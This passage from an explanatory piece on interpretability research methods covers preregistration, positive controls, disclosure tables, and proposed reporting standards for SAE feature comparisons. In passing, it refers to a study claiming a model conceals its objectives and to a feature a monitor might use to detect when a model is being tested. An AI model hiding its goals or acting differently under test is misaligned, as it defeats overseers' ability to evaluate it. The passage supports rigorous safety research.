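Preregistration means setting the analysis plan before seeing the results, so that readers can tell which choices the results could have influenced. For the study of copied digits described earlier, Merin preregistered thresholds and verdicts by saving them in a commit, a recorded snapshot of the project's files, before most of the runs.

The plan included outcomes other than success and failure. In one test, Merin replaced the model's state at several positions with the state from another problem and counted how often the answer changed to the predicted one. The result would be positive if this happened in at least 10% of pairs and the interval excluded zero, and negative if the interval's upper limit was below 2%. Anything in between was "unclear". If a positive control failed, the test was "unscorable".

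The test gave 8.1%, with an interval from 6.1% to 10.3%. Under the rule, this result counted as unclear, even though the whole interval is above zero and a researcher without a plan could have presented it as a discovery.

Positive controls also revealed a faulty method. Merin first used a test based on probe accuracy to check whether a state reflects a calculation, and it gave a positive result on one model. The test then failed on a case where the calculated value had to be present because the model was about to write it. Merin designed a replacement, fixed its threshold and tried it on new controls before using it on the original question. For an SAE study, a positive control could be a set of pairs with an obvious difference, such as English and French versions of a request. If the pipeline finds no feature for that difference, its failure to find one for tests is weak evidence that none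 exists.

Preregistration did not prevent every adjustment. Merin's first study of sums in word problems missed its threshold, with a result of 0.118 against 0.15, and the second study had a threshold of 0.025. The paper discloses this in an appendix that gives the status of every analysis:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and verdicts were fixed in a commit before the run |
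| Rule before running | The analysis was added later, but its interpretation was written down before the result |
| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data came in, but there was no frozen plan |
| Pilot | The run served to choose a design and had no decision rule |
| Post hoc, no rule | The analysis was added later, without a rule |

The appendix also records an error in the frozen code, which applied an accuracy requirement of 0.90 instead of the registered 0.50. Merin corrected it after the first run. When frozen code contains a mistake, correcting it and disclosing the correction is better than running the code as written.

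Mahale used a public repository. A public timestamp is stronger evidence than a commit on the researcher's own computer, where dates are easy to change. As further safeguards, he drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run and logged deviations, noting whether he made each decision before or after seeing the affected result.

For feature F, a plan could fit on one page. It would specify the confirmation templates, the tokens, the score, the expected direction, the test, the smallest difference that matters, and which results would count as positive, negative or unclear.

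### Are there guidelines for SAE comparisons?

A literature search in October 2026 found no published guideline specifically for comparing SAE features across prompts. The closest document is *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a position paper on interpretability as a whole. In it, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for community guidelines and a platform where researchers can discuss and revise them, but they state that they do not aim to give specific guidelines.

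Their examples include a few points on SAEs. Researchers should check whether a feature misses cases of its supposed concept, whether it reappears in other training runs, and whether an automatic label holds up under causal tests and comparison with random models. Under a general reporting standard, they should also provide datasets, thresholds, details of interventions and code, in a format that lets an auditor recalculate the statistics. These points overlap with the two tables above, but the examples do not cover which unit to treat as independent, how to define the family of tests, or how to analyse pairs.

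General checklists for machine-learning papers leave the same gap. The one reproduced in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers whether a paper reports error bars or significance tests and explains how they were calculated. The item is marked "yes" because the paper reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. That is reasonable for a new training method, but in a matched-prompt study it would satisfy the checklist without measuring uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

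Enkhbayar hopes that interpretability will adopt standards like those of genomics and neuroscience. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 genomics standard that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes. MIAME is a close precedent because SAE features are analogous to genes.

### A lighter standard for exploratory work

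There are good reasons not to require all of this of every study. Researchers use exploratory studies to find out which features deserve a careful test. If each one required new templates, several SAEs and an ablation experiment, people with small budgets would publish less, and would be especially likely to drop negative or partial results. The concealment note was a quick analysis of a public model, published by an independent researcher. A formal paper that met every requirement but withheld its code would have been harder to correct than the note was.

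Lan and colleagues consider similar objections. Some worry that standards restrict creativity, and they reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to removal. Others say it is too early for standards, and they reply that early drafts reveal where researchers disagree. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their replies work better for rules about reporting than for rules about methods. A required test could soon be outdated or wrong for some designs, but requiring researchers to state what they counted as independent would remain useful even if another method replaced SAEs.

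An exploratory study could reasonably meet five requirements:

1. Publish the pairs, the code and the results for all features.
2. Say how many layers, SAEs, scores and subsets of prompts were tried, including those that showed nothing.
3. Label each analysis as planned or exploratory, as Merin does.
4. Run one check on data without a real effect, such as randomly reversing the two conditions for whole templates, and report how many features still pass.
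5. Limit the claim to the pairs studied, and present any meaning or cause as a hypothesis.

None of these requires new prompts or another SAE. The fourth reuses saved scores and should take minutes. The concealment note already meets much of this standard. To meet the rest, it would need a results file for all 65,536 features, a check that keeps related prompts together, and wording that presents the 43 features as candidates.

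The full requirements should apply when other people will rely on the result, as with a claim that a model conceals its objectives, a monitor that uses F to detect tests, or a company's evidence to a regulator. An exploratory study can become the first half of such work, with its analysis unchanged, if the researcher then writes new pairs and tests the chosen features on them.
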